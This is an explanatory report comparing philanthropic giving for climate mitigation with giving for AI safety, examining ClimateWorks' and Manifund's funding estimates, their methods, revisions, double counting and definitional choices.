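# Philanthropic giving for climate compared with philanthropic giving for AI safety

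## What do donors compare when they weigh climate against AI safety?

Donors to climate and AI safety causes both hope to prevent harm on a very large scale. Climate mitigation giving funds efforts to cut or remove greenhouse gas emissions. This excludes adaptation giving, which helps people cope with warming through measures such as flood defences and heat-tolerant crops. AI safety giving funds work meant to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, through technical research, security, policy work or training people for the field. It doesn't include money that helps a hospital adopt AI.

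ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion to climate mitigation in 2024. The main AI safety funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave several hundred million dollars in 2025 and expected to give well over $1 billion in 2026. Some donors and advisers see this gap as a reason to give to AI safety. Others think even the climate total is far too small, and that donors learn little from comparing it with funding for a much younger field.

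### What each field tries to prevent

Climate donors are trying to limit a harm that has already begun. Warming brings floods, fires, droughts and crop failures, and the people who emitted least will bear much of the damage. Estimates of the death toll vary widely. *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024), by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes a World Health Organization projection of 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. It also includes a model by the researcher R. Daniel Bressler in which 2.4°C of warming causes 9 million extra deaths by 2100 and 4.1°C causes 83 million. Policies in place in 2024 pointed to about 2.7°C. Foundations gave more than $3 billion to 2,775 climate organisations in 2021, according to *Climate Funding Surged Last Year Thanks to Pledges from Billionaires* (2022), an average of about $1.1 million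 each. That could pay a small team for a year or two to press a government for cleaner electricity rules. The median recipient probably got less, because a few large groups pull up the average.

AI safety donors worry about something that hasn't happened and may never happen. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* describes the worst cases as human extinction or an equally permanent loss of power, either because people lose control of highly intelligent systems or because a small group uses them to dominate everyone else. Philosophers call such dangers existential risks. Nobody can estimate them from past deaths, so donors rely on arguments, laboratory tests of AI systems and expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, at around 5%. The grants often pay for people.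 In 2019 Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, gave $250,000 to a student side project to prepare software engineers for safety careers. The project started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it became MATS, a training programme that now takes around 100 scholars at a time. Funders choose their most successful examples for such letters, so this one may not be typical. In 2025 Coefficient gave $157 million for technical safety research through more than 200 grants, an average of less than $800,000, which is not very far from the climate figure.

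### How donors move the money

A foundation is a charity that is usually funded by one family's or one company's fortune and employs staff to choose grants. Individuals also give directly. Figures that Helen Mountford, the head of ClimateWorks, gave in the Packard Foundation's *In Conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford* imply that individuals supply between half and two thirds of giving for climate mitigation.

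Many wealthy Americans give through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and lets grants follow at any later time. The host charity owns the money, and the donor recommends where it should go. This makes giving hard to count, because a donor may put money into the account in one year and distribute it ten years later, and the grants can appear under the host's name.

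Donors who don't want to hire staff can use an adviser. Longview Philanthropy designs giving strategies for its clients and recommends particular grants. It looks for advisory clients who give at least $1 million a year, and much of the money goes straight from the client to the recipient. Manifund credits Longview with moving $60 million to AI safety in 2025. Other donors put their money into a pooled fund and leave the choices to its managers. The Astralis Foundation runs one for AI safety with well over a dozen contributors.

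In regranting, a funder gives money to another organisation or a trusted individual, who then picks the final recipients. Funders do this for speed and local knowledge. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a fundraising post for a regranting programme, describes how four regrantors gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start an AI research group called Timaeus. The group later merged with Resolution, which won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Climate philanthropy also uses regranting, on a larger scale, and ClimateWorks itself is a regrantor.

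Each time a dollar passes through another grantmaker, it may also be counted again. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants of its own, and both appear in Manifund's table. Manifund warns of the overlap but thinks it is too small to change the overall results.

### Who counts climate giving and who leads AI safety giving

ClimateWorks Foundation is an American nonprofit that has passed on more than $1 billion of other people's money in over 50 countries, according to the World Economic Forum's *What is climate philanthropy*. It also estimates each year how much the world gives to mitigation. *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) presents the sixth edition of that estimate. ClimateWorks counts adaptation giving separately. Its *Foundation Funding for Climate Change Adaptation and Resilience 2025*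 (2025) uses data supplied by 40 foundations, and ClimateWorks does not present the result as a full picture of the field.

No one else seems to count climate giving as regularly as ClimateWorks, and most writers on the subject use its figures. ClimateWorks has a stake in how donors read them, and the first recommendation in its 2026 edition is that philanthropy should increase climate funding. The closest equivalent for AI safety is the bulletin from Manifund, a platform that itself makes and hosts grants. Manifund describes many of its numbers as best guesses from public information.

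Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook and Asana co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Coefficient advises Good Ventures on where to give and increasingly advises other donors too. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors. It began funding AI safety in 2015 and now supports about a dozen causes, including global health and farm animal welfare.

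Climate and AI safety philanthropy overlap a little. *Climate philanthropy report shows disappointing lack of funding* (Beasley, 2023) names Open Philanthropy, the largest AI safety funder, among the funders of ClimateWorks, along with the Bezos Earth Fund and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation. Open Philanthropy also chose the Tara Climate Foundation as one of the winners of a $150 million regranting prize in 2022, so it has not treated climate giving as a waste.

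### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The funding-gap argument comes from a method for choosing causes, which Coefficient Giving (2025) describes as three tests. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Tractability is how much further progress philanthropic money can buy. Neglectedness is how little money the problem already attracts, which matters because the earliest funders tend to take the best opportunities, leaving harder ones for later funders. 80,000 Hours uses the same tests but calls importance "scale". It illustrates neglectedness with people rather than dollars, noting that, all else equal, the 100,000th person to work on a problem will probably achieve less than the 100th.

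None of the three tests (importance, neglectedness and tractability) is enough on its own to decide where to give. Little existing funding is no reason to give to a problem that is trivial or that nobody knows how to work on. Coefficient calls the tests proxies for its actual goal, the good it does per dollar.

AI safety did well on these tests early on. In May 2016 Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the organization would make AI a major priority that year, citing the cause's "extremely high importance, high neglectedness, and reasonable tractability".

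In April 2016, 80,000 Hours estimated that the world spent $100 billion to $1 trillion a year on climate change. It cut that figure to an effective $10 billion to $100 billion because much of the spending would have happened anyway, didn't address the extreme risks, or went to the wrong places. Even after the cut, climate scored only 2 out of 12 for neglectedness. A forum post, *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile* (2019), proposed a score of 6, then 4 in a revised version. Its main objection, a serious one, is that some problems need so much capital that $10 billion a year may still leave them badly short, so scorers should compare current funding with the amount required.

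AI safety received very little money for years. An older 80,000 Hours profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, put spending on reducing the worst AI risks at around $50 million in 2020, when companies were spending billions to make AI more capable. In 2024, 80,000 Hours moved climate change out of its top group of problems and gave neglectedness as the first reason. Its other reasons would still apply if a donor rejected the argument about money. Extreme warming had become less likely, in part because of work already done, and 80,000 Hours thought climate change was much less likely than AI, pandemics or nuclear war to cause human extinction.

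80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* gives the current version of the case. Its author, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd, compares $6 billion to $10 billion of climate philanthropy in 2024 and about $1.6 trillion of climate finance from all sources with roughly 1,000 people who research AI alignment and control (making AI systems behave as intended and limiting the damage if they don't). Todd discloses that Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, so the two organisations that have done most to spread this argument are not independent of each other. That has no bearing on whether the argument is right.

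### Three different quantities

The amount donors give, the amount everyone spends, and the good that one more dollar would do are easy to confuse. Todd's page has figures for the first two and for an amount in between. One chart shows $100 billion of climate spending and $1 billion of work on AI alignment and control, a ratio of 100 to 1. According to a note, the chart covers government and grant money and leaves out more than $1 trillion of climate finance. Including that finance would raise the ratio to about 1,600 to 1. Counting only philanthropy on the climate side, with the same $1 billion for AI, would lower it to between 6 and 10 to 1.

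All three ratios can be fair answers, depending on the question. Giving counts only philanthropic money. Spending from all sources adds governments, companies, banks and households, and in climate a lot of it is ordinary investment in solar farms or electric cars whose owners expect a return. AI safety also gets non-philanthropic money. AI companies employ safety researchers, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a research fund of more than £27 million with backing from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies. Coefficient and 80,000 Hours both use the framework, but Coefficient defines neglectedness by the philanthropic resources a cause attracts, whereas 80,000 Hours relies heavily on total climate finance when it ranks climate. The gap between the two causes is much smaller when donors compare only philanthropic money.

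A donor cares about how much good the next dollar would do, which economists call marginal value, rather than the average good done by all the dollars so far. Coefficient tries to budget on this basis. If another dollar would do more good in one of its funds than in another, it should move money to the better fund until the difference disappears.

Low total funding in a field suggests, but does not prove, that an additional dollar would do more good there, as the early history of AI safety shows. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Alexander Berger recalls that when Coefficient started in the field, a shortage of talent and clear strategy held it back at first. The field had very little money, but a donor who gave ten times as much might have found few people able to use it. By early 2025, Coefficient judged that the obstacles were funding and talent, and no longer research ideas. Its giving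 for technical AI safety then rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

The large sums already going to climate could make the next philanthropic dollar more valuable, if that dollar helps steer them. Mountford told the World Economic Forum that climate needs trillions of dollars and that philanthropy will only ever be a small part of this. On this view, the best use of a gift is to try something new and so lower the risk for the governments and investors who follow. Mountford heads an organisation that raises climate money and so has an interest in the claim, and the interview contains no estimate of how much public or private money follows a given gift.

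## How much is given to climate each year, and how is the figure made?

ClimateWorks estimates that donors gave $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion for climate mitigation in 2024. Foundations gave $6 billion of that, a figure ClimateWorks gets by adding up grants. The rest came from individuals. ClimateWorks bases that part on a market-research estimate, which accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty in the total.

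The table gives the series in billions of dollars. ClimateWorks revises its foundation figures as it receives more grant records, so the table shows both the first published figure and the latest one for each year. The totals that include giving by individuals are as first published.

| Year | Foundations, first published | Foundations, latest figure | Foundations and individuals | Share of all giving |
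|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5–9 | 0.7–1.2% |
| 2020 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 6–10 | 0.8–1.3% |
| 2021 | over 3 | 3.4 | 7.5–12.5 | 0.9–1.5% |
| 2022 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.8–12.8 | 1.0–1.6% |
| 2023 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9.3–15.8 | 1.1–1.8% |
| 2024 | 6 | 6 | 11.7–18.4 | "about 2.1%" |

The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2020) reported the 2019 figures from ClimateWorks' first edition, and Fortune (2022) reported the 2021 total. *Funding trends 2021* (Desanlis, Matsumae and colleagues, 2021) provides the 2020 figures, and *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024) provides the 2023 figures and the revised series. Each share up to 2023 is the range divided by ClimateWorks' estimate of all giving worldwide, which rose from $730 billion in 2019 to $885 billion in 2023. The 2.1% is ClimateWorks' own figure.

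Foundation giving grew to about three and a half times its size in five years, or 29% a year. ClimateWorks doesn't seem to adjust for inflation, since it reported the same $1.7 billion for 2019 in both 2020 and 2024. US prices rose by a little over a fifth in those five years, so in real terms giving grew a little less than threefold.

People keep quoting old figures for years. Writers often cite "$10 billion to $16 billion", which is the 2023 range, loosely rounded. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours gives $6 billion to $10 billion for 2024, which matches ClimateWorks' range for 2020. The actual 2024 range is nearly twice as high.

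The revisions can change a year's estimated growth. ClimateWorks' press release *In Sharp Reversal, Climate Giving Flat in 2022* (2023) put growth in foundation giving at 12% in 2022, down from 45% in 2021. The revised figures put it at about 24%, down from about 48%. Growth therefore slowed less sharply than the release suggested, and total giving probably rose a little. The 2024 figure may also rise as late records come in.

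Menon and Dooley describe the 2024 figure as a 30% rise, but $6 billion is only 25% more than $4.8 billion. Rounding probably explains the difference. They also report that clean electricity received $840 million, or 13% of all giving to particular sectors, which implies that this giving totaled at least $6.2 billion. Adding 30% to $4.8 billion gives almost exactly that. ClimateWorks could instead have cut its 2023 figure to about $4.6 billion, but none of the earlier revisions in the table lowered a figure.

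### How ClimateWorks counts foundation grants

More than 90 climate foundations contribute to the data, according to Esmaeili and colleagues. ClimateWorks fills gaps using foundation websites, tax filings and partner organisations' databases. These partners include Candid, an American nonprofit that collects grant records; Philea, an association of European foundations; and the OECD. Many of these records appear a year or more late, which is one reason the figures are revised.

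In 2021 Desanlis and colleagues had real-time data from only about 70 foundations. Some of the growth since then could come from better coverage, because a foundation that starts sharing its records adds to the total even if its giving hasn't changed. Revising earlier years would correct for this if the new foundations also shared their old records. ClimateWorks doesn't separate better coverage from real growth in its annex on method. The foundation total is also a minimum, because it will miss some smaller funders.

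ClimateWorks counts payments rather than promises wherever it knows the payment dates. If a donor spreads a $50 million gift over ten years, ClimateWorks records $5 million in each year. This matters most for very large pledges. The Bezos Earth Fund awarded $791 million in grants in late 2020, and Desanlis and colleagues left all of it out of that year's total because payments would only start in 2021. Including it would have raised the 2020 foundation total by about 40%.

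Adding up announcements therefore gives a different and usually larger number. In 2020, a group of 39 philanthropies promised to put at least $6 billion into climate by 2025. By autumn 2021 they had allocated $8.2 billion, but that figure included budgets their boards had approved for later years.

When ClimateWorks doesn't know how long a grant lasts, it assumes one year and records the full sum at the start. If a foundation gives $30 million over three years without publishing the term, ClimateWorks records $30 million in the first year and nothing in the next two, although the grantee received $10 million a year. Some of these errors cancel out across thousands of grants, but in a year with many new multi-year grants the method overstates growth, and it understates giving in the years that follow. Esmaeili and colleagues don't say what share of grants they treat this way.

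The last problem is that regranting can lead to double counting. If a foundation gives a regrantor $10 million and the regrantor passes $8 million to a group in India, the right total is $10 million, but counting both grants would give $18 million. Esmaeili and colleagues write that they take "significant measures" to avoid this, but they don't describe the measures, so an outsider can't check how well they work.

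### How ClimateWorks estimates what individuals give

Individuals leave far fewer public records than foundations do, so ClimateWorks relies on Barton Consulting and on Wealth-X, a company that sells data about rich people, for market sizing. Market sizing means estimating the size of a market from partial data instead of adding up every transaction.

For 2023, the two firms' midpoint estimate of individual giving to climate mitigation was about $10.5 billion. This excludes very large gifts, which they put at between $215 million and $1.9 billion. After its own checks, ClimateWorks settled on a range of $5 billion to $11 billion, including very large gifts.

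The firms' "midpoint" of $10.5 billion lies near the top of ClimateWorks' range, whose middle is $8 billion. With the very large gifts added, the firms' estimate would be $10.7 billion to $12.4 billion, almost all of it above ClimateWorks' upper limit. ClimateWorks therefore seems to have thought the firms' number was much more likely to be too high than too low. Similarly, in the 2021 edition, a midpoint of $7 billion for 2020 became a range of $4 billion to $8 billion after checks by ClimateWorks and the Rhodium Group, a research firm. Desanlis and colleagues called this "early research" and wrote that the foundation figure was significantly more certain.

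ClimateWorks published a 2023 total of $9.3 billion to $15.8 billion, which nearly matches the sum of its parts. Foundations' $4.8 billion plus the $5 billion to $11 billion estimated for individuals comes to $9.8 billion to $15.8 billion. Most likely the lower estimate for individuals was $4.5 billion and ClimateWorks rounded it up to $5 billion in the annex. The $0.5 billion difference hardly matters in a range that is $6.5 billion wide.

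Subtracting the foundations' $6 billion from the 2024 range leaves $5.7 billion to $12.4 billion from individuals. Individual giving is the less certain part of the total and, except near the bottom of that range, the larger part. The $6.7 billion gap between the low and high estimates is more than foundations gave that year.

The ranges for total giving in 2023 and 2024 overlap between $11.7 billion and $15.8 billion, so they alone don't prove that giving rose. The method is much the same each year, so the errors probably run in the same direction, which makes the trend more believable than the total for any one year. The foundation series is still better evidence of growth.

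Some dollars may also be counted in both parts. A rich person might put money into a family foundation one year, and the foundation might pay it out as climate grants the next. It isn't clear from ClimateWorks' annex whether the market researchers would count the gift to the foundation as climate giving.

### Has climate passed 2% of all giving?

ClimateWorks reports that mitigation received about 2.1% of all giving worldwide in 2024. It had put the share under 2% in every earlier edition of its report, and 2% had become a sort of target. In 2021, Desanlis and colleagues wrote of the need to "break through the 2% ceiling".

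ClimateWorks gives climate's share of all giving in 2024 as a single figure, 2.1%, but gives the climate total as a range, from $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion. Its summary doesn't include the total for all giving used to calculate the percentage. If the 2.1% refers to the middle of the range, about $15 billion, donors gave only about $717 billion to all causes in 2024, 19% less than the $885 billion they gave in 2023. If it refers to the top of the range, they gave about $876 billion, almost the same as in 2023.

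The top of the range fits much better. The 2.1% is then the high estimate, and the comparable figure for 2023 is 1.8%. The middle of the 2024 range would be about 1.7% if total giving stayed level. If total giving grew by more than 4%, as it did in 2023, even the high estimate would be below 2%. ClimateWorks may have lowered its estimate of total giving, which would support the 2% claim. Otherwise, climate giving passed 2% only if individuals gave close to the most that ClimateWorks thinks possible.

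The claim is better supported for foundations alone. Esmaeili and colleagues estimate that individuals gave $567 billion to all causes in 2023, which leaves about $318 billion from foundations. Climate mitigation received 1.5% of the foundation money, up from about 0.9% in 2020 on the revised figures, so foundations have clearly moved towards climate. Its share of individual giving in 2023 was between 0.9% and 1.9%, a range too wide to show much.

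### What the total leaves out

Adaptation is the largest item that ClimateWorks counts separately from its main climate total. ClimateWorks first surveyed about 40 foundations and found at least $600 million of adaptation giving in 2023. A year later, it used more detailed grant records and revised the 2023 figure to $790 million. It estimated 2024 giving at $870 million, more than twice the $400 million of 2021. Including adaptation would raise the 2024 total for foundation giving to climate by about 15%.

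Some of that growth may come from existing work being relabelled as climate work. The Gates Foundation committed $1.4 billion between 2022 and 2025 to help small farmers cope with a changing climate, and ClimateWorks notes that this work grew out of the foundation's long-standing farm programmes, now reframed around resilience. A grant that helps farmers use less fertiliser and survive droughts could reasonably count as climate giving, farm giving, or both, so the two totals can't simply be added together.

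Forest and farming grants raise similar problems within the mitigation total. ClimateWorks counts protecting an existing forest under forests, planting a new one under carbon removal, and work on crops that drive deforestation under food and agriculture. These rules determine the category of a grant that counts as climate giving, but not how much of a grant with several aims should count.

The funder group Forests, People, Climate has raised more than $1.2 billion of a planned $2 billion to end tropical deforestation and support development in the same places, according to the Packard Foundation. Someone who cares only about emissions might count half of that money. Foundations more than doubled their giving to food and farming in Africa, from $30 million in 2023 to nearly $80 million in 2024, and Menon links this to worries about food security as well as emissions. Between 2019 and 2023,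 another $2 billion, about an eighth of all foundation giving for climate, went to a mixed category that includes health, fairness for workers, innovation and sustainable lifestyles.

ClimateWorks also leaves out mission investing, in which a foundation buys shares or makes loans to serve its cause and hopes to get the money back. Desanlis and colleagues call it an important source of capital and refer readers to the Global Impact Investing Network for data. Leaving it out makes sense in a count of gifts, but it means that a donor's $20 million investment in a clean-energy venture fund adds nothing to the total, while a gift of the same size to a campaign group counts in full. The total also excludes ordinary private and public finance for clean energy, which is many times larger.

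### Where the money goes

ClimateWorks can break down giving by place for foundations, but not for individuals. It assigns money to the place where the work happens, so if an American foundation pays an American nonprofit to protect forest in Brazil, the money is counted under Brazil. The table covers the $16.4 billion that ClimateWorks tracked from 2019 to 2023.

| Where the work happens | Foundation giving, 2019–2023 | Share |
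|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | $5.2 billion | 32% |
| Global or several regions | $4.8 billion | 29% |
| Europe | $2.05 billion | 13% |
| Unknown | $890 million | 5% |
| Latin America, including Brazil | $800 million | 5% |
| Africa | $750 million | 5% |
| China | $665 million | 4% |
| India | $590 million | 4% |
| Rest of Asia and Oceania | $500 million | 3% |
| Indonesia | $175 million | 1% |

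Of the money that went to a single country or region, about two thirds went to the United States, Canada and Europe. In 2024 the United States and Europe received over 70%, and Menon says that the gap grew that year. The imbalance is larger when measured by where the recipient organisations are based. Groups based in the United States and Europe got at least 75% of all foundation funding from 2019 to 2023, although only about 45% went to work in those places. Much of the money meant for poorer countries, or for the world as a whole, goes first to an organisation in a rich country.

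Esmaeili and colleagues describe giving to Africa and Latin America as rising rapidly, by 173% and 160% between 2019 and 2023. Total foundation giving grew by about 180% in those years, so both regions' shares of the total fell slightly. Brazil's share fell much more, from about 4% to just over 2%, although its funding rose from $70 million to about $95 million.

Menon blames the imbalance on practical barriers. Foundations have little capacity to vet organisations in countries they don't know. Some boards limit where staff can give, cross-border rules are expensive to follow, and funders doubt that local groups could use much more money. Part of the imbalance could also be deliberate, since a donor may think that a change in American or European law affects emissions well beyond the US or Europe. How much is deliberate can't be worked out from the regional figures.

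Adaptation giving is distributed differently across regions. Africa received the largest share of the money that went to a single region, followed by the United States and Canada. Asia and Oceania, home to more than half of the world's people, together received less than 10% of the total.

### Can anyone check the count?

Candid and Philea hold large collections of grant data, but ClimateWorks uses data from both, so they are not fully independent checks on its figure.

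Giving USA, an annual estimate of American charity, provides a rough check on ClimateWorks' figure. It put all American giving in 2020, including gifts from companies, at $471 billion. About 3% of that, or $14 billion, went to "environment and animals", a category that covers far more than climate, including conservation and animal shelters. Americans supplied a little over 60% of the world's giving that year. If they supplied the same share of the $6 billion to $10 billion that ClimateWorks estimates was given worldwide for mitigation, they gave roughly $4 billion to $6 billion, or between a quarter and two fifths of the American environment and animals total.

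The estimate seems plausible, if a little high at the upper end. It can't be confirmed this way, partly because some climate gifts are counted in other categories. For example, the Doerr family's 2022 gift of $1 billion for a climate school at Stanford would probably appear under education.

### Signs of what happened after 2024

ClimateWorks published its 2024 figures in June 2026, so a full count for 2025 will not be available for some time. Menon concluded from surveys and interviews with funders that climate giving held steady or rose in 2025. This evidence is weaker than grant records because funders still committed to climate are probably more likely to answer a climate survey than those who have left.

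Some funders did leave. Breakthrough Energy, Bill Gates's climate organisation, closed its climate programme in March 2025, according to press coverage quoted in Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025). Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, then put $3.5 million into a new innovation initiative. Its climate fund invested $40 million in 2025 and planned at least as much for 2026. The $40 million is under 1% of what foundations gave to climate in 2024, so funds of this size can't make up for the loss of a major donor.

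The signs for 2026 also conflict. In June, *An Influx of Climate Cash* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, described many philanthropists as backing away from climate giving while Michael Bloomberg announced $590 million in new environmental commitments. These are promises, and "environmental" may cover more than climate. If Bloomberg paid the whole sum to mitigation over five years, it would add about $120 million a year, or 2% of the 2024 foundation total.

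In November, The Rockefeller Foundation's *Climate and Health Funders Coalition Awards $225 Million in First Year* (2026) announced grants from a group of foundations that work together on climate and health. Some of that money may count as adaptation rather than mitigation, and ClimateWorks will count the awards across several years where it knows the payment dates.

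## How much is given to AI safety each year, and how large is the gap?

Donors gave roughly $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give up to about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both sums are totals of the rows in Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026. If climate giving has stayed at its 2024 level, it was 21 to 32 times AI safety giving in 2025 and will be 6 to 10 times in 2026. Climate giving from foundations alone would be about 11 times AI safety giving in 2025 and about 3 times in 2026.

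The 2026 figure for AI safety consists mostly of plans, and even the 2025 figure includes guesses. One funder supplies more than half of the money in both years.

### Coefficient Giving's three figures for 2025

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and helping new organisations start) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). As of September 2026, it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March, it had warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because some of its teams would spend their time creating new organisations that could use more money later.

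Manifund takes a different number for 2025 from Coefficient's public grants database. For that year, the database lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million from Coefficient's main AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI. It also lists 43 grants worth $85 million from a second fund, Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities, which brings the total to $409 million.

Much of the confusion comes from the second fund. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes it as support for work that falls outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, such as academic research, career grants and projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement. The fund focuses mainly on AI and engineered pandemics. Only some of its $85 million is therefore AI safety fieldbuilding, and only that part should be counted. Coefficient's own figure of $351 million falls between the totals with and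 without the full $85 million, which would fit if about a third of the fund's money went to AI fieldbuilding.

Missing records could explain the difference just as well. Manifund found three large AI safety grants from 2026 that Coefficient had announced but not entered in the database: $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for the research lab Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. On 1 November the two funds together listed only $287 million for 2026, less than Coefficient says it committed in August. The second fund's 2025 total also fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants.

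The $351 million figure is probably the better one for AI safety as defined here, and it is the only one directly comparable with the 2024 and 2026 figures. But Coefficient doesn't mention AI policy grants in describing it, so it may be somewhat low. Using it instead of $409 million would lower the 2025 total for the whole field from about $570 million to about $510 million.

### The other funders

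The table gives the bulletin's rows in millions of dollars. The last column describes what stands behind each 2026 figure.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a page since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Stated maximum for all its causes |
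| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | Plan, with over $60 million raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Ten months of grants, extrapolated |
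| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | 10 | Estimate from a pledge over several years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Ten months of grants, extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Estimate |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the biggest newcomer. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for what it calls AI resilience. Manifund nearly doubled that figure to estimate the full-year total. By November the foundation still hadn't published a list of recipients, so outsiders can't check how much of the money is for safety.

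Some of the 2025 figures are also uncertain or missing. The $15 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is an estimate. Astralis has no 2025 figure, although it deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, some of which must have been in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which made $7 million in grants that year, is not in the table.

Only about a third of the 2026 total, a little over $600 million, can be traced to listed or announced grants. Coefficient accounts for about $527 million, including three grants missing from its database. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn and in 2026 also for Dustin Moskovitz, has published $63 million of grant recommendations. BlueDot and Manifund had together given about $16 million by November. The rest of the total is based on funders' statements about their plans and on Manifund's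 guesses.

Funders' plans for AI safety giving have proved both too low and too high. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14 million to $28 million but recommended more than twice the upper figure. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund finds no sign that the money arrived. Manifund's summer edition estimated Longview's giving for the year at about $350 million, by doubling a six-month rise of $177 million in a running total on Longview's website. The November edition gives a figure of $200 million.

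Falling share prices could also disrupt the plans. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how exposed the field's funding is to a crash in AI valuations. Chen, who founded Manifund and knows many of the funders, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a lot of their wealth tied to AI, but does not calculate how much.

A more cautious total for 2026 is about $1.34 billion, still more than twice the 2025 figure. This total leaves out the OpenAI Foundation, which has not yet published its grants, holds Longview and Macroscopic at their 2025 levels, and counts only the $60 million that Astralis had already raised. It also uses the lower estimate of $25 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund from Manifund's *Trace* (2026), a database of AI safety grants.

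Double counting matters much less, because the possible overlaps come to about $50 million, or under 3% of the 2026 total. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot made $9 million of its own grants in the first ten months of 2026. The Tactical Opportunities Fund had sent $2.8 million through Manifund by November. The Long-Term Future Fund, the predecessor of the Transformative AI Fund, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors fund projects together. The largest possible overlap is Moskovitz's own money, $29 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $5 million through Lightcone Commons, which Coefficient may include in its billion.

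Trace isn't an independent check, because Manifund built it partly from the same public lists and filled the gaps with its own estimates. For a sense of scale, it had tracked $3.5 billion of AI safety funding by November 2026, with dated grants going back to 2007. Foundations gave $6 billion to climate mitigation in 2024 alone.

### What counts as AI safety?

The rows in Manifund's bulletin don't all cover the same kinds of work. Coefficient's row excludes its separate biosecurity programme, which committed $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. Manifund counts all of the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience work, which covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effect of AI on young people.

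A grant to study how chatbots affect teenagers may be worthwhile, but it isn't meant to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. If the OpenAI Foundation split the $250 million equally among its four subjects, about $63 million would go to model safety, and the 2026 total would fall to about $1.67 billion. The true share for model safety could be much higher or lower.

Biosecurity grants are harder to classify. Many donors worry that AI will help someone design a dangerous virus, and better masks or pathogen detection would reduce that harm, but they'd also be useful if AI had never existed. A strict count leaves these grants out, while a broad one adds Coefficient's $150 million. The same problem affects smaller funds. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund chose in 2025 and assigns 86% of the money to AI and 7% to biosecurity.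 Counting only the AI share would reduce the fund's row for 2025 from $35 million to about $30 million.

Other funders focus mainly on AI's current effects on jobs, schools, courts and elections. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Packard, launched the Humanity AI coalition and pledged $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year if paid evenly, to give ordinary people more influence over how AI develops. Most of this money falls outside AI safety giving as defined here, though the coalition lists security among its priorities.

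There is a decent argument for counting public-interest AI work in the AI safety total. ClimateWorks defines mitigation broadly enough to include grants for workers who lose their jobs when a coal mine closes, and grants for workers who lose their jobs to AI are an almost exact parallel. Dividing a broad climate total by a narrow AI total makes the gap look larger than it would if the same rule applied to both. On the other hand, the climate total excludes adaptation, and a fair amount of public-interest AI work resembles adaptation more than mitigation, since it helps people cope with a technology that others are building.

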